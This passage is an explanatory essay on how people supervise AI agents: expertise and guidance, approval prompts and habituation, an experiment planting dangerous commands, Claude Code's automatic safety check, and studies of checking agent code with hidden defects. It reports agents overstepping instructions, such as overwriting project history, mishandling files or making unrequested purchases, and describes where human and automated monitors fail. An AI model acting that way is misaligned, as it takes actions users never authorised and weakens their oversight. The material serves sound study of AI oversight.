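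That result is typical of an incomplete reversal, in which guidance stops helping but does no measurable harm to learning. In a complete reversal, the method that works better for novices works worse for experts, though experts usually still do better than novices with either method.

In this research, "expertise" is specific to a task. Kalyuga remarks that even preschool children can be experts at folding paper. The same person can therefore need guidance for one step of a job and not for the next. People can also have firmly learned habits that are wrong, and may prefer them because using familiar knowledge takes less effort than working something out. A volunteer who has always handled American dates will read 04/05 as 5 April without hesitation, even where it means 4 May, and see no need for help.

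### How large the reversal is

The best estimate of how expertise changes the guidance people need comes from a meta-analysis by Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod (2025), which combined 176 effect sizes from 60 studies with nearly 6,000 participants. Learning & the Brain's *One Size Doesn't Fit All* summarises the meta-analysis for teachers.

| Learners | Effect of high rather than low support | What it means for the average learner |
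|---|---|---|
| Low prior knowledge | d = 0.505 | With high support, outscores about 69% of those with low support |
| High prior knowledge | d = −0.428 | With low support, outscores about 67% of those with high support |

Both effects are more than twice as large as the biggest overall average for learner control (0.19). In a study with equal numbers of both kinds of learner, they would almost cancel out, leaving an average of about 0.04.

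The reversal was larger among older students and largest in higher education, though few studies covered primary schools. It was smaller in languages and the humanities, so the Shakespeare experiment may show a larger reversal than most studies in its field.

Most of this evidence compares people who already differed in knowledge, and those who knew more may also have been more interested in the subject or better at studying. Researchers could rule this out by training a randomly chosen half of a group of novices and then giving everyone the same lesson with either high or low support. Rey and Fischer (2013) pointed out in *The expertise reversal effect concerning instructional explanations* that nobody had yet tested the effect by creating expertise this way.

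Teachers also can't work out from the figures when to withdraw support, because prior knowledge and support both vary by degrees. A student with "high" knowledge in one study might have counted as a novice in another.

### How much guidance, and who chooses it

The expertise reversal effect concerns how much guidance people receive, but it doesn't show who should decide the amount. A program can include or omit worked examples for everyone, or it can let learners choose whether to open them.

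Novices learn more with examples, but that justifies making examples compulsory only if novices would otherwise neglect them. They might, since many students who used Aleven and Koedinger's geometry program made repeated mistakes without asking for a hint. Experts learn more without examples, which is a reason to leave the examples out for them, and a program can do that without giving anyone a choice.

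A rough calculation shows what else we would need to know:

effect of letting people choose = share of occasions when they take the guidance × effect of the guidance − cost of choosing

Suppose people open the worked example on 40 percent of occasions (an invented figure) and that having to choose does not itself reduce learning. Compared with having no examples, novices would gain 0.4 × 0.505, or about 0.20, rather than the 0.505 they would gain if the program always showed the example. Knowledgeable learners would lose about 0.17, rather than the 0.428 they would lose if the examples were compulsory. This calculation assumes that guidance is equally useful every time. If novices opened the examples only when they were stuck, having the choice might reduce their gain by much less.

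For the supervisor of an agent, guidance might be a checklist or a note in the log explaining a step. Unlike the Shakespeare experts, who wasted effort by checking the notes against what they knew, a supervisor has the job of checking an agent's statements against what she knows.

Suppose the agent logs that the British tax year ends on 5 April and that it read 04/05 as 5 April. The first note helps the volunteer, but the treasurer already knows it. A treasurer who knows that the list puts the day first could spot the error at once from the second note, while the volunteer might accept it as another fact about tax. Designers could reasonably hide general rules from people who know them, gradually as their skill grows. They should be much slower to hide the agent's assumptions, because experts are the most likely to notice a wrong one. None of these learning experiments tested this, since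 their materials were not supposed to contain mistakes.

### Knowing the task and knowing the agent

A supervisor may have domain knowledge (she understands the subject of the task), tool experience (she has used the agent a lot), or both. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), a study of how developers supervise coding agents, required participants to have both. They needed at least three years of professional or research experience with software, so that they could judge an agent's output, and regular practice with agents, so that they would have their own supervisory habits.

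The largest body of evidence on domain knowledge is Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude, the company's AI model, read each transcript and rated the user's expertise at that task on a five-point scale. A senior engineer asking a first question about the programming language Rust would therefore count as a beginner, while an accountant who has never used Python but knows exactly which rules a script must follow to reconcile the accounts would count as an expert.

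Claude also judged whether each session had succeeded. A verified success also required firm evidence, such as passing software tests, saved code changes that matched the request, or the user's confirmation that the work was done.

| Outcome | Novice sessions | Sessions with higher ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate and above) |
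| Verified success after running into trouble | 4% | 15% (expert) |
| Abandoned after running into trouble | 19% | 5–7% (all other ratings) |

"Trouble" includes errors, failed tests and visible frustration, and an abandoned session is one that failed without producing any code. The figures are adjusted for the type, subject and estimated value of the work, the month, and whether the user had a software job. Most of the improvement came between the novice and intermediate levels, so a working knowledge of the subject seems enough to get most of the benefit.

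Users' occupations mattered much less. People in software jobs reached verified success in about 30 percent of sessions, compared with 26 percent for everyone else. In sessions that produced code, the ten largest occupational groups all came within seven percentage points of the software group, and managers did slightly better.

Some of the expertise gap between 15 percent and about 30 percent may come from the way Anthropic measured it, because Claude rated expertise and success from the same transcripts. It judged expertise partly by what users asked it to verify and by whether they corrected Claude more than it corrected them. A user who asks Claude to run the tests will look more expert, and if the tests pass, they also count as evidence of success. When a session goes wrong for a reason unrelated to the user's expertise, the user may ask vague questions about errors they don't understand,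 and so look like a novice. Comparing similar tasks doesn't remove this problem.

This objection applies less to occupation, because Claude inferred occupation from clues such as file names and vocabulary, and had instructions not to treat coding as a sign of a coding job. But occupation is a poor measure of programming knowledge. A lawyer who chooses to use a coding agent probably knows more about programming than most lawyers do, so the small gap between occupations doesn't show that programming knowledge is unimportant.

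Ma, Koedinger and Wu (2025), in *Not Everyone Wins with LLMs*, avoided the problem of the shared transcript by asking people about their experience and grading their work against a fixed marking scheme. They studied 36 students on a graduate data science course for product managers, ranging from computer science students to business students with little technical background. All of them could use a Google AI assistant in their assignments.

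Students with more technical experience did better when they had two weeks for each assignment. Self-rated AI familiarity and self-rated communication skills did not make up for a lack of technical experience. This advantage may have disappeared in class exercises of about 15 minutes, perhaps because nobody had time to use what they knew. Students with more experience also asked the assistant for improvements, such as a better chart, while novices mostly used it to fix the error in front of them. A short demonstration improved students' prompts, but Ma and colleagues think learning to evaluate the results probably takes guided practice with feedback.

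Ma and colleagues' study was small and covered one course in spring 2025, and current assistants are much more capable. In a data science course, technical knowledge is domain knowledge, as accounting is for an accountant, so the study's emphasis on technical experience need not conflict with Anthropic's finding that having a software job matters little. In both studies, knowing the subject helped people get good work from an AI system. Ma and colleagues' study also provides some evidence that knowing the system is a weak substitute for knowing the subject.

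Neither study measured how well people catch errors. Claude could record a verified success if the treasurer thanks the agent, even if the wrong receipts went out. Skill in Python did not help the programmers in Kaufman and colleagues' study recognise wrong assertions. People with more domain knowledge also hand over more work at a time. In the Anthropic sessions, an instruction from a novice typically led to about 5 actions and 600 words of output, while one from an expert led to 12 actions and 3,200 words. An expert who checks only when the agent stops therefore has much more to check than a novice does.

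### What long-time users do differently

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) also examines what changes as people gain experience with the agent itself. People who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times let it run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with over 40 percent among people with 750 sessions behind them. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns (the stretches of work between one instruction and the next), compared with 5 percent for new users.

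Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. The technology site The Decoder played down the change, reporting that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Both descriptions fit the data, since the interruption rate nearly doubled but experienced users still let about 91 percent of turns run uninterrupted.

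Even if the change is real, experienced users may not be better supervisors, because harder tasks could explain both trends. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may take on more challenging work, which needs more human input. Approving every step also becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. Among customers who build their own agents on Claude, people were involved in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks and 67 percent on the most complex.

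Longer turns would raise the interruption rate even if people paid no more attention:

chance of interrupting a turn = 1 − (1 − chance of interrupting at each action)^(number of actions)

If a user has a 1 percent chance of interrupting at each action, she will interrupt about 4.9 percent of turns with five actions and 8.6 percent of turns with nine. This gap is nearly as large as the one between new and experienced users. Anthropic did not publish the length of turns by experience, so we can't tell how much of the difference between those users turn length explains.

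Settings may also explain part of the change. When Anthropic collected these figures, Claude Code asked for approval of every action by default, so new users got approval prompts whether or not they wanted them. Users who turn the prompts off can no longer use them to refuse an action and have to interrupt the agent instead. A higher rate of interruptions could just mean that people are stopping the agent in a different way.

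People may turn off permission prompts because they trust the agent or because they are tired of clicking. By June 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 62 percent of users had either used a mode that skips permission checks or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands. In August, the company made auto mode the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans. New users on those plans now start with few prompts, so the February figures describe a choice that many users no longer have to make.

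People who keep using an agent may also have behaved differently from the start than those who stop. For example, 20 of 100 new users might always approve actions automatically, while the other 80 never do. If all 20 keep using the agent but only 30 of the others do, the share who approve automatically rises from 20 to 40 percent, although nobody has changed their behaviour.

Some selection of this kind seems likely. The February study covered only people who had signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time it appeared must have averaged about five a day, including weekends. Such heavy users are unlikely to resemble the average newcomer.

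The same difficulty affects evidence that experienced users get better results. In *Learning curves*, Anthropic (2026) analyzed conversations with its chatbot and found that people who had signed up at least six months earlier succeeded about 5 percentage points more often than newer users. The gap was about 3 points among people doing the same narrow task, and about 4 after also adjusting for factors such as country and model version. People may learn to use the chatbot better over time, but Anthropic says that early users may simply be more technical, and it could not observe people who had stopped using the chatbot.

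Long-time users of the chatbot were also less likely to hand over a task with a single instruction and more likely to work through it in several rounds. In Claude Code, however, long-time users gave the agent more freedom. Experience with AI therefore doesn't always lead people to delegate more, and the product and type of work probably matter too.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and found that the autonomy they gave their agents varied more between developers than between activities. A different mix of activities is therefore less likely to explain the February trends, though tasks within an activity can still differ in difficulty.

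The survey also shows that careful habits in one task may not carry over to others. Of the developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61 percent often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents approved actions this way more often than those who didn't. That doesn't necessarily mean that knowing about the dangers makes people careless, since those who rely most on agents could have both more to approve and more chances to hear about incidents.

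Developers with a lot of domain knowledge don't necessarily want to let agents run alone. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) observed 13 developers and surveyed 99, all with at least three years of professional experience. These developers planned the work, actively supervised the agents and gave them only a few tasks at a time. But they did not always read the code, and the study did not measure how many errors their supervision prevented.

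Counting interruptions can't settle the matter either. Anthropic had Claude sort the reasons for interrupting, and the most common was to supply missing technical context or a correction, at 32 percent. Another 17 percent of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7 percent when users had received enough help to continue alone. Among Anthropic's own staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Fewer interventions can be a sign that the agent needs less correcting.

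So the February figures show that long-time users exercise control differently, but not that their control is more effective. To test that, researchers would have to give new and long-time users the same tasks and settings, with the same seeded errors. They would also have to measure domain knowledge separately, since people who use an agent every day may learn about the work as well as the tool.

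The distinction between the two kinds of experience also matters for guidance. A treasurer who is new to the agent needs to know what the Stop button cancels and which files the agent can change. A volunteer who has run hundreds of sessions already knows this, but may still need an explanation of the list's date format and when the tax year ends. If the software stopped showing explanations after a certain number of sessions, the volunteer would lose the ones they still needed.

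## Approving an agent's actions one at a time

The treasurer and the volunteer know different amounts about tax, but either can pause an agent by not answering its approval prompt. If they refuse the action, the agent has to find another way or stop.

### What a prompt lets the user decide

Approval prompts give the user full formal control over pace, because no action that needs approval can happen until she agrees. She doesn't have to recognise when she needs a pause, which people watching a video often fail to do. But she has to stay nearby to answer the prompts. Anthropic explained in *Auto mode for Claude Code* that users couldn't start a large task and walk away under Claude Code's old default.

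The user has less control over what the agent does because she can only accept or refuse its proposals, and she has to judge them from what the prompt shows. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) found that most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, the least informative of the formats compared.

Approving a routine-looking command such as *python3 setup.py* authorises whatever code the script contains. The example comes from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Missing or poorly informed user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt told the user too little (some reports involved both). If the treasurer's agent asks to run a script called *assign_tax_years.py*,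 she can delay her decision as long as she likes without learning that the script reads dates with the month first.

Reviewing actions one at a time can also hide their combined effect. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that an action can be acceptable by itself and still complete something the user has forbidden. Suppose the treasurer tells her agent never to make donors' details public. She approves a request to copy the donor list into a folder, and an hour later approves a request to create a public link to that folder. Neither request mentions both donors' details and public access. The researchers built a review screen that stated the combined consequence. People approved fewer unsafe actions with it than with a log containing the same evidence, though the study was too small to establish the size of the difference.

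### Why people stop reading prompts

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked 107 software practitioners how they handle permission requests. About 48 percent said they read them carefully, 34 percent that they skim them, and 21 percent that they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. People tend to describe themselves as more careful than they are, so these figures probably overstate how carefully practitioners review requests.

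One cause is habituation, in which people gradually respond less to something that keeps recurring without consequence. A user who has given the same answer to forty similar prompts may answer the next one before reading it. Developers call this approval fatigue. Salerno and colleagues warn that software shouldn't treat a run of approvals as a stable preference, since the user may just be tired of answering.

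Reviewers may also relax over months. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes submitted by AI agents. The approval rate rose from 30.1 percent in the first half of their reviews to 36.8 percent in the second. Comments per review fell by 22 percent from the first tenth to the last. Approvals of human-written changes in the same projects did not rise, so the reviewers were probably not becoming more lenient about everything. Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation, because the reviewers who approved more also commented less. But better code would also lead to more approvals and fewer comments. The researchers had no measure of the code's quality and accept that they can't rule this out.

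Harmful requests are also rare, which makes reading every prompt seem like a waste of time:

reading time per harmful action caught = reading time per prompt / (share of prompts that are harmful × chance of recognising one)

Suppose one approval prompt in 500 is for a harmful action, reading a prompt properly takes 20 seconds, and the user recognises half of the harmful actions. She then spends 20 / (0.002 × 0.5) = 20,000 seconds, or about five and a half hours, reading prompts for each harmful action she catches. That is a good use of her time if the action would have deleted the charity's records. But a user who approves every prompt immediately is right 499 times out of 500, and she sees nothing in those 499 prompts to remind her how much damage a harmful action could do.

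Prompts also interrupt the many people who move on to other work after handing over a task. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, half the developers said they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Those who found approval requests and other interruptions more demanding were slightly more likely to report this (a correlation of 0.22). A single survey can't show whether the interruptions caused these approvals.

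Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) reviews experiments on two similar failures in people using earlier automated systems. Automation complacency means monitoring a system too little, which happens when the person's own tasks compete with it for attention. Automation bias means relying too heavily on a system's advice. It leads people to miss problems the system didn't flag (errors of omission) and follow wrong advice (errors of commission). Approving a harmful action because the agent proposed it is close to an error of commission.

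The review found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as beginners. Simple practice did not overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias, which also affected teams. Knowing the subject therefore can't help a supervisor much if she isn't paying attention, and reminding her to read every prompt is unlikely to be enough.

### A dangerous command among routine ones

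In August 2026, Anthropic published a direct test of whether people notice a dangerous request. Through a research vendor, the company hired 1,053 professional testers for what they knew only as a coding study. They worked in a test environment where an agent asked them to approve its commands. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a plainly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

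143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused to approve the dangerous command. The automatic check in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. People caught about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. The automatic check did equally well throughout.

The fall from 17 to 5 percent is consistent with habituation, but it could also come partly from differences between testers, because those who clicked quickly would reach their fiftieth prompt sooner. Anthropic doesn't explain how it chose when to show the dangerous command, so the two explanations are hard to separate. Habituation can't be the whole problem, since about five in six testers approved the command even when it came early.

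Anthropic also doesn't report how often these testers refused safe commands. Suppose they refused 3 percent, the rate at which Claude Code users refuse prompts in ordinary work. Their sensitivity, d′, would then be about 0.8, roughly half of Amira's in the earlier example, and their bias, c, would be about 1.5, meaning they were extremely reluctant to refuse. Without that reluctance, they would have caught about 65 percent of the dangerous commands but also refused 35 percent of the safe ones, too many for anyone to work that way for long. On these assumptions, people would need prompts that made dangerous commands easier to recognise, as well as instructions to be stricter.

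### What the person adds to the automatic check

A person could still be useful alongside the check if they caught commands it missed. Anthropic reports that testers refused 6 commands that the check allowed, and that the check blocked 800 that testers approved.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Check allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

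If either the person or the check can stop a command, together they catch:

(937 + 6) / 1,053 = 89.6 percent

The check alone catches 89.0 percent, and adding the person raises that by about half a percentage point. People stopped 6 of the 116 commands the check missed. They would have stopped about 17 if they had spotted these as often as they spotted the rest, so the commands that got past the check seem to have been harder for people to spot too.

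The same table shows that a more attentive person who caught 60 percent of the commands the check missed would raise the combined rate to about 95.6 percent. A second reviewer's value therefore depends on how many of the first reviewer's misses they catch. The testers caught few commands, and the check also caught most of those.

Several features of the study limit how far its results apply to ordinary users. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose from a dangerous command and less reason to read the prompts. They may have been more careful than usual, though, because they knew someone was evaluating them. Anthropic also has a financial interest in the results, since it sells the product whose check did so well.

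Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the study can't show how people differ in catching them. Everyone might catch about one in seven, or about a seventh of people might read every prompt properly while the rest read none. The average would be 13.6 percent either way, but in the second case, removing the prompts would take real protection away from a minority of users.

People did much better in an experiment with decisions closer to everyday life. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) had people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through 18 actions in a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass. The 34 participants who decided on each action individually blocked 59.6 percent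 of these unrequested actions and refused only about 6 percent of the actions the tasks required.

Conditions in Yan's study were far more favourable than in Anthropic's. More than a third of the requests went too far, the prompts described each action in plain language, and the whole day took less than two and a half minutes of participants' time. The outcome measure also differs slightly. Thirty of the 34 participants let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had requested but many travellers would welcome, so some of the approvals that Yan counted as failures may have been sincere.

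In another group, an AI model allowed eight of the eighteen actions, all of them required, and passed the other ten to the participant, including all seven that went too far. These participants blocked 53.9 percent of the actions that went too far, no more than the first group. The first group's eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone, so filtering might help more over a working day.

A third group wrote standing rules in advance and blocked only about 40 percent of excessive actions. This was largely because most of their rules required the assistant to ask for approval, and they then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions it asked about. All three groups still reported feeling highly in control, with no reliable difference between the third group and the others.

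### Why users reject plans more often than prompts

Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts, according to Anthropic, which takes this as a sign that many click without reading. The figure is weak evidence by itself, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99 percent of requests if 1 percent were harmful. The evidence that people miss dangerous requests comes from the planted commands.

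The same users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents before starting work. Perhaps they examine plans more closely, or perhaps they just have stronger preferences about them. The rejection rate can't tell us which:

rejection rate = share bad × P(reject given bad) + share good × P(reject given good)

Suppose, for illustration, that 40 percent of plans contain a serious flaw. Users who rejected 90 percent of the flawed plans and 5 percent of the sound ones would reject 39 percent overall. Users who noticed no flaws but rejected 39 percent of plans because they wanted a different approach would have the same overall rejection rate.

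The high figure does suggest that many people read plans, since they could accept them as automatically as they accept commands. Users' preferences probably explain much of the figure. When Wu and colleagues asked why developers intervened while an agent was working, 65 percent said it had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction, and 54 percent said it had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach. Only 34 percent mentioned a risky or destructive command. A plan sets out direction and approach, which users can compare with what they had in mind. Rejecting a plan also wastes little work, because the agent hasn't started and can revise it.

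Acting on a preference can still be effective control. If the agent plans to email every donor when the treasurer wanted only drafts, rejecting the plan improves the outcome, and only she knew what she wanted. But she could make that correction and still overlook that, in the same plan, the agent will read dates with the month first. Only a test with deliberately planted errors can measure how well people detect flaws in plans.

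### Automatic checks by default

Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code on 14 August 2026, a week after publishing the study. In October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. Users who had set a different default kept it, and anyone can switch back.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier engineering post, describes the procedure. The agent can read files, and edit those inside the project folder, without a check. A model reviews the remaining actions. It receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. When the model blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software goes back to prompting the user for approval.

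The argument for the change is that it protects people better than the prompts they were clicking through. Many had already given up on prompts, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. For those users, the automatic check is clearly an improvement. Simon Willison, an independent developer writing the day after Anthropic's announcement, agreed that asking people to click "OK" every few steps doesn't make them safe. But he pointed out that the check had missed 11 percent of the dangerous commands, and he prefers to run agents without access to anything they could damage.

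Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the controlled study, because users chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for riskier work. The percentages also depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flagged in each mode.

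The argument against the change is that it removes the user, the only one who knows what they meant, from the decision. In its engineering post, Anthropic reports that an earlier version of the check missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped its instructions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up" a set of code changes without meaning that it could overwrite the project's history. That user could have corrected the mistake if they had been shown a prompt and had read it. The 1,053 testers lacked this advantage because they had no intentions of their own for the project.

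Anthropic partly agrees, calling auto mode "arguably a regression" in the post for people who carefully review every action, and still recommending in the August announcement that users review high-stakes changes themselves. The disagreement is therefore partly about which user to compare with the check. The check replaces a veto that may have worked for careful readers but that people who approve by habit hardly ever used well. The advice about high-stakes changes depends on people reading a few important prompts much more carefully than the testers read theirs. That is plausible, but neither Anthropic's study nor Yan's tested it.

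The automatic check is also meant to block only actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems, while a supervisor has to worry about other failures as well. Recording a gift under 5 April instead of 4 May is none of these, so the check isn't designed to catch it. The treasurer would probably have approved it too, and her next chance to find the error would be in the finished receipts.

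## Checking an agent's finished work

Unlike an approval prompt, a finished receipt shows the treasurer what the agent did, and she can take as long as she likes to read it, but she may still miss the wrong date. In the most detailed experiment so far on how people check an agent's work, participants missed most of the hidden errors, even though they nearly always checked more than they had to.

### An agent that was sometimes wrong

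Before running that experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI, who often judged its output by whether it seemed to work. One started checking again only after an AI cited an article that did not exist. The interviews led the researchers to compare obvious errors with errors that have no visible sign.

The study had 36 participants with at least basic Python, who each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent wrote one function per task. In two tasks, its code was correct. In two others, it contained a silent defect, a deliberately planted error that the automatic checks did not catch. In the remaining two, the code failed the checks and a comment pointed out the problem. Participants did one task of each kind, saw how their three solutions had fared, and then did one more of each kind.

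Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples, question the agent and reread the requirements. The code had to pass automatic checks before they could submit it, but the instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functionality.

To measure perceived oversight, the researchers asked participants to rate from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the code met every requirement, and how thoroughly they had checked the agent's suggestions. Behavioral oversight was what participants were seen doing to evaluate the code, such as running a new example. Effective oversight was whether they found and fixed the silent defect.

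In the billing task, the agent had to combine a member's approved charges, refunds and cancellations into one total. Its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Whether a test exposed this depended on the example a participant chose (the amounts here are invented):

| Example | Correct total | Agent's total | Exposes the defect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved charge of $50 | $50 | $50 | No |
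| Approved charge of $50, cancelled charge of $20 | $50 | $50 | No |
| Approved charge of $50, refund of $50 | $0 | $50 | Yes |

The second test is sensible, since the requirements mention cancellations, but it can't reveal this error. The treasurer has the same problem with dates. A gift dated 04/05 would reveal that the agent had swapped the day and month. A gift dated 04/04 wouldn't, because both readings give the same date, and one dated 25/12 might not, because the agent may infer that 25 can't be a month.

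### Where the checking broke down

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects, or 39 percent. (There should have been 72, but one person did nothing on their last task.) In 65 of the 71 cases they went beyond the compulsory checks, so most failures did not come from a refusal to check. The researchers traced how far each participant got:

| Step | Cases that reached it | Share of the previous step |
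|---|---|---|
| Received code with a silent defect | 71 | |
| Checked a risk related to the requirements | 40 | 56% |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 | 88% |
| Recognised the defect | 30 | 86% |
| Fixed it | 26 | 87% |

Multiplying the rates gives the chance of getting through every step:

40/71 × 35/40 × 30/35 × 26/30 = 0.563 × 0.875 × 0.857 × 0.867 = 0.366

Participants fixed two more defects in other ways, at least one of them by reading the code directly. Including these brings the overall success rate to 0.366 + 2/71 = 0.394.

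Most of the 43 missed defects went undetected because of what participants chose to check. Participants who relied on the compulsory checks alone missed 6. Those who added only generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its code, missed another 23. In 5 cases, participants tested a real risk but the wrong one, as with the cancelled charge above. The other 9 misses came later, when participants misread revealing evidence (5) or recognised the defect but failed to fix it (4).

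If everyone had checked a relevant risk and the later rates had stayed the same, they would have fixed 26/40 (65 percent) of the defects. If instead everyone who obtained revealing evidence had recognised and fixed the defect, the success rate would have risen only to 37/71 (52 percent). The 65 percent figure is probably too optimistic, because people who don't think of a relevant check may also be worse at interpreting its results.

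Distinguishing a generic check from a relevant one also takes some judgement. The researchers classified participants' messages and tests by hand. A second researcher independently classified about a quarter of them and agreed with the original classification 75 percent of the time.

The task was to merge duplicate class tags regardless of capitalization, so that "HIIT" and "hiit" would count as one. One participant described noticing that the supplied example didn't test this requirement, trying it, and seeing the code fail. Another participant also had evidence that the code worked, since the tests and compulsory checks had passed, but concluded from this that the solution was correct without asking what that evidence left out.

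The overall success rate depends heavily on which defects the researchers planted. Nine of 12 participants fixed the billing defect, but only one of 12 fixed a defect in code that merged overlapping class times. The defect was that the code also merged back-to-back classes, so a class from 9 to 10 and another from 10 to 11 became a single two-hour block. Participants' average confidence was above 4 in both tasks.

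### Confidence, felt thoroughness and pauses

Participants' confidence ratings were little help in finding the defects they had missed. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed a defect, they rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5. Participants saw their results after the first three tasks, but their calibration did not clearly improve. Their average confidence on tasks with silent defects was 4.17 before the feedback and 4.09 afterwards.

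Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings. When people rated themselves above their own average, they had typically spent longer on the task and run the code more often, but someone who usually gave a 5 was not necessarily more careful than someone who usually gave a 3. The sixteen participants who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated their thoroughness an average of 0.93 points higher for the one they fixed.

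The ratings don't show that feeling careless would have warned participants in time, because they gave them at the end of each task, when finding a defect could already have made them feel thorough. Felt thoroughness was also only weakly correlated with time spent (0.26), so time spent explained little of the variation in it.

Participants who fixed a defect spent 62 percent of the task without typing, compared with 43 percent for those who missed it. Those who fixed it may have been reading the code or thinking about unusual cases. Typing speed and cursor distance did not distinguish the two groups, so a record of activity alone could make a careful reader look idle.

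Successful tasks took 10.8 minutes on average, compared with 5.8 for unsuccessful ones. Some of the extra time must have gone into repairing the defect after finding it, and waiting for the agent to make a correction could also add pauses, so forcing people to pause might do little good. Participants' eye movements, heart measurements and breathing measurements, recorded with smart glasses and a watch, did not reliably predict who would find a defect.

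### Skill, feedback and obvious failures

Beginners fixed 2 of 12 silent defects (16.7 percent), intermediate programmers fixed 39.1 percent, and advanced programmers fixed 8 of 14 (57.1 percent). But there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People's experience with AI agents had no detectable link to their success, which fits the earlier evidence that knowing the tool is a weak substitute for knowing the subject.

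Participants fixed 28 percent of silent defects in the first half of the experiment and 51 percent in the second, although they were no more likely to check beyond the minimum. The clearest improvement was in recognising defects. Of the participants who obtained evidence that revealed a defect, 11 of 15 understood it in the first half and 19 of 20 in the second.

Feedback may have caused the improvement, but participants had also gained practice, and some had become suspicious. One participant failed a task they thought had gone well and concluded that there might be "a trap in the questions". Supervisors rarely get a list of the errors they missed, so they may not improve in the same way.

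Obvious failures seem to make people more careful, though perhaps only briefly. When a silent defect came immediately after a task with a visible failure, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. If the effect does fade this way, a reliable agent's occasional obvious mistakes will do little to keep its supervisor alert, because many correct results will usually follow each one.

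However, the second figure comes from only six people, and with one more success among those 11 cases, the difference would have been compatible with chance on a simple statistical test. Dissanayake and colleagues describe the fading as suggestive, and they also found no overall benefit from a visible failure earlier in the same round.

### How developers check agents' work

Developers at work can choose how much to check, and many say they cannot read everything. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 69 percent agreed that reviewing code line by line can't keep up with what agents produce, and 51 percent found it hard to spot problems in plausible-looking code. The most common review methods were comparing the output with the requirements (63 percent) and inspecting the changed lines (56 percent). Only 38 percent relied on automated tests, and 21 percent on another developer.

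Comparing code with the requirements can still fail if people mainly match the wording. In Kaufman and Murali's study of AI-written assertions, the developers who thought aloud often compared parts of an assertion directly with the function's description. In one of the study's examples, a function should report whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a threshold. An AI-written assertion includes pairs, distances and the threshold, so it appears to match. But it leaves out pairs of equal numbers, so it would reject a correct answer for the list [2, 2].

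Interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues help explain how developers cope with the volume. The 17 participants talked about reviewing finished work more than any other kind of oversight, and many used shortcuts. Some checked the agent's plan and assumed the agent had followed it. Some took passed tests as proof that the code was correct. Others skimmed the code, the agent's summary or its stated reasons for anything that looked odd. Developers tended to trust the agent when they were unfamiliar with the programming language or library. One gained confidence when two agents gave similar answers.

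Each shortcut saves the treasurer time by giving her something easier to check than the work itself, but each can hide the date error. The agent's plan may include the step "assign gifts to tax years" without mentioning how it will read dates. Two agents may agree because both read the month first, so their agreement doesn't show that the dates are right. A test will miss the mistake if its only example is dated 04/04.

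If tests captured everything people wanted, people could in principle ignore the code altogether, as one developer suggested. But someone must think of those tests, and in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, most people failed to think of the right test.

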